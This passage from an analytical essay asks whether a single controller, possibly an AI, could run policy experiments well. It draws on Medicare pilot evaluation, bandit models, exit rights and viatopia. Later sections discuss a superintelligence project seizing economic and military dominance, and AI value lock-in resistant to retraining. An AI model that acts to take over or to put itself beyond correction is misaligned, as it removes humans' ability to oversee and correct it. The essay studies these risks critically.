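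Few pilots have passed this test. According to TechTarget's *CMMI has lost $5.4B. Now, lawmakers are questioning its value*, a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted 70 pilots between 2011 and 2024, and the government had expanded four of them. The chairman of the House Budget Committee called this failure, but it can also be a sign that the test works. Chinese ministries, which judged their own trials without such a test, turned 54 per cent of them into national policy. If CMMI could certify its own pilots, it might have expanded dozens.

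Congress has a second judge outside the agency, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of laws and programmes. CBO (2023) reviewed evaluations of 49 pilots that the centre began in its first decade. Six had produced statistically significant savings, and the actuary had certified four of those. The centre spent $7.9 billion on running pilots and saved $2.6 billion on care, a net cost of $5.4 billion (the figures are rounded), or about 0.1 per cent of Medicare's net spending. CBO did not measure whether care improved, or count any savings that the pilots had inspired in the wider health system.

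The actuary and the secretary, who must both agree, seem to have erred both in withholding certificates and in granting them. Two of the six pilots with clear savings never got a certificate. Another of the six, which coached people at risk of diabetes on diet and exercise, was certified but showed no savings after the government expanded it, and had reached only 4,848 people by 2021.

In the diabetes programme, the agency also told the actuary evaluating its work what to leave out. People who avoid diabetes live longer, and Medicare pays for their care in the extra years. Conway (2016), a senior agency official, wrote to the actuary in a one-page memo, *Actuarial Certification of Prevention Models*, that the cost of longer lives was "not appropriate for consideration". The actuary certified the programme less than four weeks later, according to the dates in CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications*.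 The agency's decision was probably right, because a health programme should not be penalised for helping people live longer, but a controller could restrict its evaluator in the same way for worse reasons.

CBO had made a much larger mistake in 2016, when it told the House Budget Committee that the centre would save about $34 billion over ten years. It had assumed that the centre would keep finding successful pilots at a steady rate, but the centre did not. CBO published the correction itself and explained what had gone wrong, which it could do because its own reputation did not depend on the centre's.

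### What protected the actuary

The Social Security Administration's chief actuary looks fairly independent on paper. Under the law set out in the agency's *Appointment of the Administrator and Chief Actuary*, the Administrator, who heads the agency, appoints the actuary and is the actuary's superior, but can dismiss the actuary only for cause. The actuary must also follow professional standards of independence.

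These protections were already in place in 2003, when Congress was debating whether Medicare should pay for prescription drugs. Members asked the chief actuary, Richard Foster, what the bill would cost. The Administrator, Thomas Scully, ordered him not to answer, and an assistant warned Foster that "the consequences of insubordination are extremely severe". Foster did not respond to several requests. Thirteen House Republicans had said they would vote against the bill if it cost more than $400 billion over ten years, according to California Healthline's *CMS Actuary Told To Withhold From Lawmakers Cost Estimates*. After the bill passed, the White House put the cost at $534 billion.

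GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004) notes that Scully did not object to Foster's methods or to his preparing the analyses, and that the White House budget office received similar analyses. Foster had sound standards, full access to the data and a legally protected salary, but he lacked permission to publish. The health department's inspector general investigated, and *Statement of Dara Corrigan* reported that the actuary had no legal authority to give Congress information on his own, because the Administrator had the final say.

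Other institutions revealed what had happened. On 12 March 2004, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* cited one of Foster's emails in reporting that he had been ordered to withhold his estimates. Six days later, a group of senators asked GAO for a legal opinion. GAO concluded that the department should not have paid Scully's salary, because Congress had barred the use of public money to pay any official who stops an employee from talking to Congress. The Justice Department's lawyers thought applying that ban here would be unconstitutional. By then the bill had become law and Scully had left the government.

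The inspector general worked inside the department and still wrote a critical report, which is some evidence that internal evaluators can be honest. But the report became public in a country with a hostile opposition, a free press and an election four months away.

| What independence takes | Chief actuary | Congressional Budget Office |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Set by law and profession, but the agency can rule on which costs count | Its own |
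| Information | The agency's records | Mostly evaluations that the centre commissioned |
| Money | The agency's budget | Congress |
| Safety from reprisal | Dismissal only for cause, by the official it may embarrass | Out of the agency's reach |

Courts provide very little of this protection because the law bars them from reviewing which pilots the centre runs, where it runs them, when it ends them or whether it expands them. They might still protect an actuary from unlawful dismissal. The centre can end a pilot at any time, and in 2025 it decided to end four early, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What did CMS learn from its Accountable Health Communities model?*. It can also start pilots without asking Congress to approve each one. National Law Review's *Election Year Politics and Policy at CMMI* counts about 35 under way in 2026 and describes them as a relatively quick way to pursue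 the administration's priorities, so some may be policies presented as trials.

The independence of these judges depends mainly on Congress, which wrote the actuary's certificate into law, pays for CBO and GAO, and could abolish the centre. A controller could copy the certificate, the published evaluations and the rule on dismissal, but not a legislature outside its control, because it would then no longer be a controller. Foster had some protection because Scully controlled neither the press nor the Senate. A controller's actuary would not have that protection.

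### Leaving as a verdict

People can judge a region by leaving it, without needing an evaluator. A family that leaves judges the region by its own standards, knows it from living there, and pays its own moving costs. If the family moves to a region with a different ruler, the old ruler cannot easily punish it. Few auditors meet all four of these conditions as well as such a family does.

A trial can give misleading results if people are free to leave. Suppose a controller tries a new labour law in a region of 1,000 workers. It raises the yearly income of 600 of them by 10 and lowers that of the other 400 by 20, so the average change is −2. If half of the workers who lost income move to a region with the old law and regain their old incomes, the average change among the 800 who remain is +2.5, and the law looks like a success.

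The standard statistical remedy is to count everyone in the region where they started, wherever they live now. The 200 who left then count as zero, and the average is +2. This average correctly measures the law's effect on people who can escape it. If the controller applied the law everywhere, nobody could escape, and the average worker would lose 2.

The controller could instead forbid people to move during the trial. It would then measure −2 and, if it cared only about income, make the right decision. But suppose the law also let employers read workers' letters, and the controller kept no figures on that. With the borders closed, there would be no departures to show that something was wrong, and the only evidence would be what the controller had thought to measure.

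Nearly all the American centre's pilots have been voluntary, and CBO thinks this is one reason they saved so little. Doctors and hospitals joined pilots they expected to profit from and dropped out if they lost money, and the centre may have had to offer better terms to keep them. A hospital that drops out has judged whether the pilot was good for the hospital, not whether it was good for patients or taxpayers.

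The centre has therefore begun to make pilots compulsory. One gave hospitals a target price for each hip or knee replacement, including recovery. The centre excluded volunteers for the last three years. Its evaluators estimated savings of $180 million in that period, according to TechTarget's *CJR Model's $180M savings pave way for nationwide expansion*, although the fall in payments was not statistically significant. A version covering more than 2,500 hospitals is due to begin in 2028. Hospitals will not be able to leave it, but they can lobby Congress and complain to newspapers.

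Some designs reduce the conflict. A lottery can decide who receives an offer, and people can still refuse it. In the centre's Accountable Health Communities pilot, the lottery decided which patients got help finding housing, food or transport. The controller could also randomly assign laws to regions, let people move, and count departures as evidence, as in the example of the two school policies. If 20 per cent of residents left the regions with the new law and 5 per cent left the others, the law would probably be the reason for the difference.

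This is the best arrangement available to a controller, and it would expose many bad local policies. It cannot expose a problem that all the regions share. If the controller listened to telephone calls everywhere, nobody could escape it by moving to another region, so the records would suggest that people were content. A government that loses residents also loses their taxes and sometimes its power, but the controller would lose nothing, because it would still govern them in their new region. It could also change how it counted moves.

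### Rivals are biased too

Governments are also poor judges of one another. They flatter themselves, disparage their enemies and excuse their allies. North Korea's rulers have not publicly concluded that the South is better run, even after watching it grow rich for half a century. A defender of the controller could fairly ask why many prejudiced judges should be better than a single careful one.

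Biased judges can still provide useful evidence if their biases run in different directions. Suppose a government praises 95 per cent of its good policies and 70 per cent of its bad ones, while a hostile neighbour praises 50 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. If half of the policies are good, the government's praise alone raises the chance that a policy is good to only 58 per cent. If the neighbour praises it too, the chance rises to 87 per cent, provided the two judge separately. Copying an enemy's policy is stronger evidence than praising it, because copying takes effort and may be embarrassing. Two departments of one government that wanted to please the same ruler would tend to praise the same policies, so the second department's praise would add very little.

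Competition between governments also protects researchers outside government who judge the results. Wang and Yang, who showed that China chose favourable sites for its trials, work at American universities. The Chinese government published most of the documents they used, so a controller that was equally open could face similar scrutiny. But Wang and Yang did not need Beijing's goodwill to keep their jobs, and under a single controller no university would be out of its reach.

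Rivals can also share an error for centuries. In 1780, Britain, France, Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands and Denmark all had colonies worked by slaves, and they fought one another over the sugar islands. All of them profited from slavery, so their agreement that it was acceptable counted as no more than one opinion. Competition for sugar probably made it harder for any one of them to stop. But Vermont, then a small self-declared republic, and Pennsylvania could act without permission from an empire that sold sugar. Vermont had banned adult slavery in its 1777 constitution, at least on paper, and Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780.

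## Would differences between communities last under one controller?

A region that wanted to break with the rest, as Vermont did over slavery, would need the controller's permission to try something unusual and again to continue after a bad start. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton, his term for a single decision-maker at the highest level, might deliberately keep different societies going, but it would have to do so while believing that one of them was better than the rest.

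### Dropping a good idea too early

Decision theorists study this problem by imagining a gambler choosing between slot machines, or "bandits", that pay out at unknown rates. The gambler can keep playing the machine that has done best so far or spend money to learn about another. Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) applies this to a shop that does not know which of two prices will earn more and learns only from sales at the price it is charging. Even a shop that makes the best use of its information may, after bad luck, settle on the worse price for good, because it gets no new evidence about the other price once it stops charging it. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

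The same thing can happen with institutions. Suppose a controller's present court system has a good year 60 per cent of the time, and a good year is worth 1 and a bad year 0. A new system would have a good year 80 per cent of the time, but the controller doesn't know that and treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely (a uniform prior). Its best guess for the new system is therefore 50 per cent, which is lower than the present system's 60. The new courts may still be worth trying, because the controller can keep them if they do well and abandon them if they don't. It values each year's results at 0.9 times those of the year before.

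The mathematician John Gittins worked out how to value such a gamble. The *Gittins index* of an uncertain option is the sure yearly payoff that would be equally attractive, given that the decision-maker can quit the uncertain option at any time. When the alternative is a sure payoff, the best rule is to experiment only while the index is higher than that payoff (*Rationally Biased Learning*, 2017).

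*Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules in Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) has a table of these indices for medical treatments that either succeed or fail. Its entries are totals over all future periods, and dividing them by ten gives the yearly figures for a discount factor of 0.9. The new courts start with an index of 0.703, above the old courts' 0.6, so the controller tries them. If the first year is bad, the index falls to 0.500 and the controller goes back to the old courts. It never tries the new courts again, because running the old ones gives it no information about the new ones.

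The new courts have a bad first year with probability 0.2, and the controller then permanently loses an institution that is a third better than its own. Even after a good first year, two bad years would bring the index down to 0.516. Including such later runs of bad luck, the chance that the controller eventually drops the new courts is more than one in four. This is not an error by the controller's own standards, because quitting is the best policy on average over all the success rates it considers possible.

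### What rivals or patience would change

Governments that start with different beliefs will give up at different points. The table uses Katehakis and Derman's figures for four such governments, each deciding whether to leave courts that give a guaranteed reward of 0.6.

| Belief before any trial | Index at the start | After one bad year | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, as if it had already seen one bad year | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.302 | 0.249 |
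| Open-minded (uniform prior) | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.302 |
| Hopeful, as if it had already seen one good year | 0.800 | 0.635 | 0.516 | 0.434 |
| Enthusiastic, as if it had already seen three good years | 0.872 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.581 |

The doubtful government would never try the new courts on its own. The enthusiastic one gives up at the outset only if the first three years are all bad, which would happen to the new courts less than 1 per cent of the time. If the doubtful government watched its neighbour have eight good years out of ten, its best guess at the new courts' chance of a good year would rise to 69 per cent and it would switch, provided it was willing to learn from its neighbour, which the American record suggests is far from certain. The enthusiastic government's citizens bear the risk, because they would be the ones living under the new courts if those courts really had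 a good year only 30 per cent of the time.

A controller could get some of the same benefit by appointing regional governors with different hunches, though it would have to let an enthusiast continue a trial that it would stop under its own index. It could also try the new courts in several regions at once. With five regions, three good results would be enough to keep the index above 0.6, and courts with an 80 per cent success rate would produce fewer than three only about 6 per cent of the time. A controller with 100 regions also has far more to gain from a discovery than the single gambler in the example, because it can use the discovery in all of them. A competent controller would therefore persist much longer than the example suggests with a policy that one region can try alone. The example fits better where the controller can run only one version at a time, as with a world currency or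 the procedure by which a ruling group picks its members.

Patience also helps. Katehakis and Derman note that a discount factor can stand for the chance that the whole experiment continues for another round, so a ruler who expects to lose power soon should discount heavily, while an AI system that expects to last for centuries has less reason to. At a discount factor of 0.99, which *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) uses for its table, the index with a uniform prior starts at about 0.87 and is still about 0.70 after one bad year. A second bad year would bring it below 0.6, but good courts start with two bad years only 4 per cent of the time. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that for an extremely patient decision-maker, the index comes close to the highest average payoff that is still plausible,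 so such a controller would judge every untried institution by the best it might plausibly achieve.

At any fixed discount rate, a decision-maker has some chance of permanently dropping the better option. Gutin and Farias, in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, avoid this with a discount factor that rises over time, which makes the decision-maker increasingly patient. A controller could adopt the same rule, but the people living under it have ordinary lifespans and might reasonably object to living with bad courts as part of a test that will benefit their great-grandchildren.

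### Keeping a bad idea too long

Central authorities can also make the opposite mistake and keep funding failures. The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that socialist firms spent carelessly because they expected the state to cover their losses, and he called this a *soft budget constraint*. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) why a rational lender might keep paying.

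Suppose a regional governor asks a controller for 10 to start a scheme. A good scheme returns 15. A bad one returns nothing unless the controller spends another 10, and then it returns 14, for an overall loss of 6. Once the first 10 is spent, the controller will finish a bad scheme, because spending 10 to get 14 is better than getting nothing. Governors know this in advance, so if they enjoy running a finished scheme whatever its quality, those with bad ideas will apply too. If half of all ideas are bad, the average result is a loss of 0.5. If the controller could convince governors that it would never pay twice, those with bad ideas wouldn't apply, and the average over all ideas would be a gain of 2.5.

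Dewatripont and Maskin found that dispersed lenders are better at refusing to keep funding bad projects. In their model, a small bank runs out of money after the first loan and needs a second bank to finish the project. The first bank then has less reason to supervise carefully, because the second would take part of the benefit. This lowers the project's value, and if finishing it returns only 9, nobody will lend the 10 it needs. Small banks can therefore credibly threaten to cut off funding, while a rich bank cannot because it has the money to back down. The drawback is that small banks also refuse to fund good projects that are slow, such as one that costs 20 over two rounds and returns 26.

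The evidence that central governments can't end their experiments is mixed. China eventually dropped its county budget reform, and the American innovation centre has ended pilots early. But neither the reform nor the pilots had put a whole society on a new system. Closing a region's legal order after thirty years would mean undoing marriages, contracts and careers, which would be harder for a controller that cared about the people affected.

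To learn well, a controller would sometimes have to promise to continue an experiment through bad years, and at other times promise to stop funding it. In either case it would later have a good reason to break the promise, and nobody could enforce it.

### What makes a promise to a region credible

Gabriella Montinola, Yingyi Qian and Barry Weingast thought they had found a one-party state that had partly solved this. In *Federalism, Chinese Style* (1995), they argued that decentralisation supports economic growth when local governments run their own economies, can't shut out one another's goods and have to bear their own losses. The central government must also be unable to take back their powers at will. China had no constitutional court to guarantee this, but the reforms had made the provinces rich and given them allies, so the centre could no longer take power back easily. When conservatives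 in Beijing tried to recentralise after the crackdown of 1989, provincial leaders resisted, and the attempt largely failed.

That protection did not last. A tax reform in 1994 raised the central government's share of all public revenue from 22 per cent to 56 per cent in a single year, although Beijing handed much of the money back. Xi Jinping recentralised power more widely after 2012. The provinces lost some of their protection as Beijing became less dependent on their money and their officials' cooperation.

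Goldstein and Salib describe a similar problem within countries, using a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When a revolution threatens, a rich elite promises to tax itself and share the money. The poor know that the elite will break its promise once the threat fades, so they have reason to revolt now. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because the vote is hard to take back. Regions bargaining with a future controller would be in the same position as the poor. They might get generous terms while they still had armies and factories the controller needed, but they would have to turn those terms into lasting power before the need passed.

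Forethought considers it plausible that the first project to build superintelligence could rapidly automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise its own army and disarm everyone else without bloodshed. Such a controller would not depend on any province for taxes or soldiers. The project might hand power back, for instance by publishing its AI models, but that would be its own choice. Forethought's proposal for a temporary arrangement has a precedent in Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments founded in 1964 under interim terms and made permanent through an agreement signed in 1971. Intelsat's members were sovereign states, though, and some could have built their own satellites if the talks had failed.

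### A controller that only keeps order

Perhaps a controller should not choose among institutions at all. It could stop communities from attacking one another, guarantee that anyone may leave, and let people live as they like. This is the strongest alternative to a single ruler running experiments, because residents would create the variety themselves and no planner would have to keep approving it.

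In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick made the classic case for letting people choose among many communities. He began with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them, but every inhabitant has the same power and can leave for a world of their own. Everyone else would immediately leave a tyrant's world. The only worlds to last would be those whose inhabitants could not imagine a world they would prefer. Since real people can't create worlds this way, Nozick proposed the nearest practical equivalent, a framework in which people start communities, recruit members and leave if they are disappointed. A community could be as strict, pious or communist as its members wished. He thought nobody knew enough to design the best society, so it was wiser to let people try many and abandon the bad ones.

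Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described in more detail how this could work in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his story, people with different ideals settle on separate islands under a common authority called UniGov. It prevents wars, deals with harms that spread between islands, such as pollution, and protects the right to leave. It also has to deal with the problem that some islands tax themselves heavily to educate their children, who then move to low-tax islands after graduating.

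Both versions still let people judge a community by leaving it, but they do little to help communities correct their mistakes. Goldstein and Salib argue that isolation is normally dangerous. Someone who retreats to the desert to avoid hearing unwelcome moral truths may die there, and his ideas will die with him. An authority that protects every community from its neighbours, and perhaps feeds it when the harvest fails, removes that danger. The community can then go on for centuries without meeting anything that would make it reconsider. If the authority refuses to feed it, children go hungry because of their parents' beliefs, so a decent authority will probably provide the food. The community then has a soft budget constraint, as the factories did.

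Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, calls a milder version of this outcome "perpetual pluralism", in which every community is tolerable and none improves. Ramsahoye sorts futures by how well communities preserve their culture and how easily people and ideas cross between them. When cultures are weak and borders open, one way of life spreads everywhere, and when cultures are strong and borders closed, communities become prisons.

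Migration between communities could erase most of a difference within a century. As a rough illustration, suppose everyone in one community follows a custom that nobody follows in another of the same size. Each year 1 per cent of each population moves to the other, and the movers keep their old habits. The gap shrinks by 2 per cent a year, so it halves in about 34 years, and only 13 per cent remains after a century. The gap would shrink more slowly if newcomers adopted local habits, or if people moved because they already preferred the custom at their destination. But in the second case, each community's success would show only that its rules suited people who had chosen them.

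### Who enforces the right to leave

A legal right to leave doesn't help much unless people can use it. They have to know that other places exist, be able to earn a living there, and find somewhere that will take them in. Somebody must also help them if their community tries to stop them from leaving.

Children are the hardest case, as Nozick acknowledged. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The Amish feared that high school would draw children away from the faith. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the Court had not asked most of the children what they wanted, and one of them might have hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut. A controller would have to decide how much schooling to require in every community. Requiring enough to make leaving easy would cause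 some communities to disappear within a few generations, but requiring less would leave some adults free to leave yet unable to manage anywhere else.

Filters and closed borders that protect a culture from a more aggressive one also trap its members and keep out ideas they might learn from. Aaron Aggarwal, a contributor to Ramsahoye's article, calls this the symmetry problem and leaves open whether defences can be selective enough to avoid it. AI might make the problem worse, since Ramsahoye imagines communities that, in the extreme case, produce members built to share the community's values. Nobody there would ask to leave, and interviewing every resident would reveal no complaints.

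To know whether anyone is being held against their will, the controller has to inspect every community, including those founded by people who wanted to be left alone. It also has to decide whether a debt, a threat of hellfire or the loss of one's children counts as force. Ramsahoye wants intervention to be non-coercive by default, but allows targeted interventions against communities that trap their members and even considers "elimination" for expansionist cultures that nobody can contain. The controller's job began as keeping the peace, but these powers go well beyond those of a night watchman.

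Among rival governments, people trapped in one country can sometimes get help from another that has its own reasons to give it. West Germany already regarded the East Germans who fled through Hungary in 1989 as its citizens, and the East German government could not make it send them back. Under one controller, every border guard, court and possible destination answers to the same authority. That authority might protect people very well from a cruel local elder, quite possibly more reliably than today's governments, which often turn refugees away, but people would have no outside protection from the controller itself.

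### Aiming for a good halfway point

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a goal that sounds more modest than any of these designs. A society reaches *viatopia* when it is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like, much as lost hikers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know the way home. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes wealth, knowledge, peace and trade, a low risk of catastrophe, and ways of making decisions that let better arguments win. It should also keep many possible futures open. Unlike a controller with fixed aims, a viatopian society would expect to revise its aims.

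Goldstein and Salib object that proposals like this sound liberal in the abstract but may turn illiberal in practice. MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia requires a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In Goldstein and Salib's example, a small group with good morals could seize power, end democracy and steer society to a future worth 50 per cent of the maximum, with a 20 per cent chance of success. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly lead to a future worth 45 per cent. The coup's expected value is only 10 per cent (0.2 × 50), but it is the only path with any chance of reaching the threshold. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which path a believer in viatopia should choose.

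The example is a weaker argument against MacAskill than it looks. His definition describes a condition worth reaching, but it doesn't imply that anyone should gamble everything to reach it. Someone who wanted the best average result would keep democracy in this case unless the plotters had a better than 90 per cent chance of success. A more serious worry concerns another item on MacAskill's list, that nobody should be able to overturn the viatopian arrangements easily. Somebody has to be strong enough to prevent that, and has to decide which reforms count as overturning the arrangements.

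Goldstein and Salib have a similar concern about the *long reflection*, an earlier idea from MacAskill and Toby Ord that MacAskill now treats as one possible form of viatopia. Humanity would first make itself safe from disaster, then take as long as it needed to work out what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib calculate that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be about 360 times larger after 200 years. A society that wanted two centuries to prepare for changes on that scale would have to delay them, perhaps by banning AI development or the settlement of space. A controller running the pause could let communities differ in religion, schooling and marriage. But it would have to stop them from trying anything new enough to affect everybody, and people might learn the most from those experiments.

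Goldstein and Salib also consider handing the whole reflection to a superintelligent AI, which could do it in an hour. If its conclusions shocked people, society could force everyone to obey them or leave the AI to argue its case like anybody else. They prefer the second option but doubt it would change much, since the AI might fail to persuade anyone.

### Could an AI bind itself?

A human ruler's promise to leave communities alone can end when the ruler dies or a successor reinterprets it. By contrast, *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions built on advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values and pursue it competently for millions of years or longer, if no outside power could defeat them.

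Digital storage is one reason to think so. Suppose a controller's commitments exist in a single copy with a 1 per cent chance of corruption each year. Its chance of being corrupted within a century is 63 per cent. Now suppose the controller keeps five copies, compares them each year and restores any that differ from the majority. The check would fail only if at least three copies were corrupted in the same year. If faults strike the copies independently, the chance of that happening within a century is about 0.1 per cent. Storing a constitution this way would protect it from drift caused by copying errors or by a generation forgetting its purpose.

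Goldstein and Salib reply that such permanence depends on a single dominant institution with uncontested economic and military power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They say that whether one could arise is a question about politics more than technology, and that elections, rights and the separation of powers all stand in its way. They also doubt that people who can make contracts and laws of any strength and duration would choose a bargain that nobody could undo. These are good reasons to think lock-in may not happen, but they offer no reassurance once a controller has taken power, because the controller is then the dominant institution they describe.

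The controller might try to use the same techniques on itself, to lock in a promise to let communities differ. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster made this story a standard example of self-binding. But a controller has no such crew, because any subordinate system strong enough to hold it to its promise would be a rival authority.

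An AI, though, might not need anyone else to hold it to a promise to leave communities alone. If leaving them alone were among its basic aims, it would not want to interfere, and it would try to pass that aim on to its successors because doing so would serve the aim. This is the best argument for self-binding, and such a promise may well be more reliable than any human oath. But it depends on who can retrain the system. If a ruling group can, the promise binds only the AI, and the group can order a new version when the promise becomes inconvenient. If nobody can, the promise is as firm as Finnveden and his colleagues suggest, but any error in it is just as hard to correct.

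Errors are likely, because a short rule has to cover cases its writers never saw. In 1829 the British governor-general, who ran India for the East India Company, banned sati, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. Ramsahoye cites the ban as a case of outsiders ending a local moral catastrophe. A controller bound never to interfere in a community's customs would have had to let the burnings continue, but letting it interfere whenever it judged a custom cruel would also have given it the Company's power over everything else.

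The promise could have an expiry date, as Forethought suggests for the first AI project's governing rules. That would limit how long a mistake could last, but when the date arrived the communities would have only the bargaining power they had kept. The controller could also be a group of several governments, which Forethought favours partly because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. The governments would check one another, but communities outside the group would still depend on its members disagreeing.

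The remaining possibility is to let the communities amend the promise, say by a two-thirds vote that the AI is built to obey. If they could enforce such a vote, they would hold the final authority, and the AI would serve as a federation's civil service. If they could not, their power to amend the promise would depend on whether the AI continued to obey them and how it counted the votes. Forethought warns that a country with advanced AI could multiply its population very fast, using digital citizens or artificial wombs and robot carers, and so outvote everyone else. It therefore recommends fixing each country's share of the votes at the start. It concedes that the shares could become very disproportionate as populations change, and a community founded a century later might have no vote.
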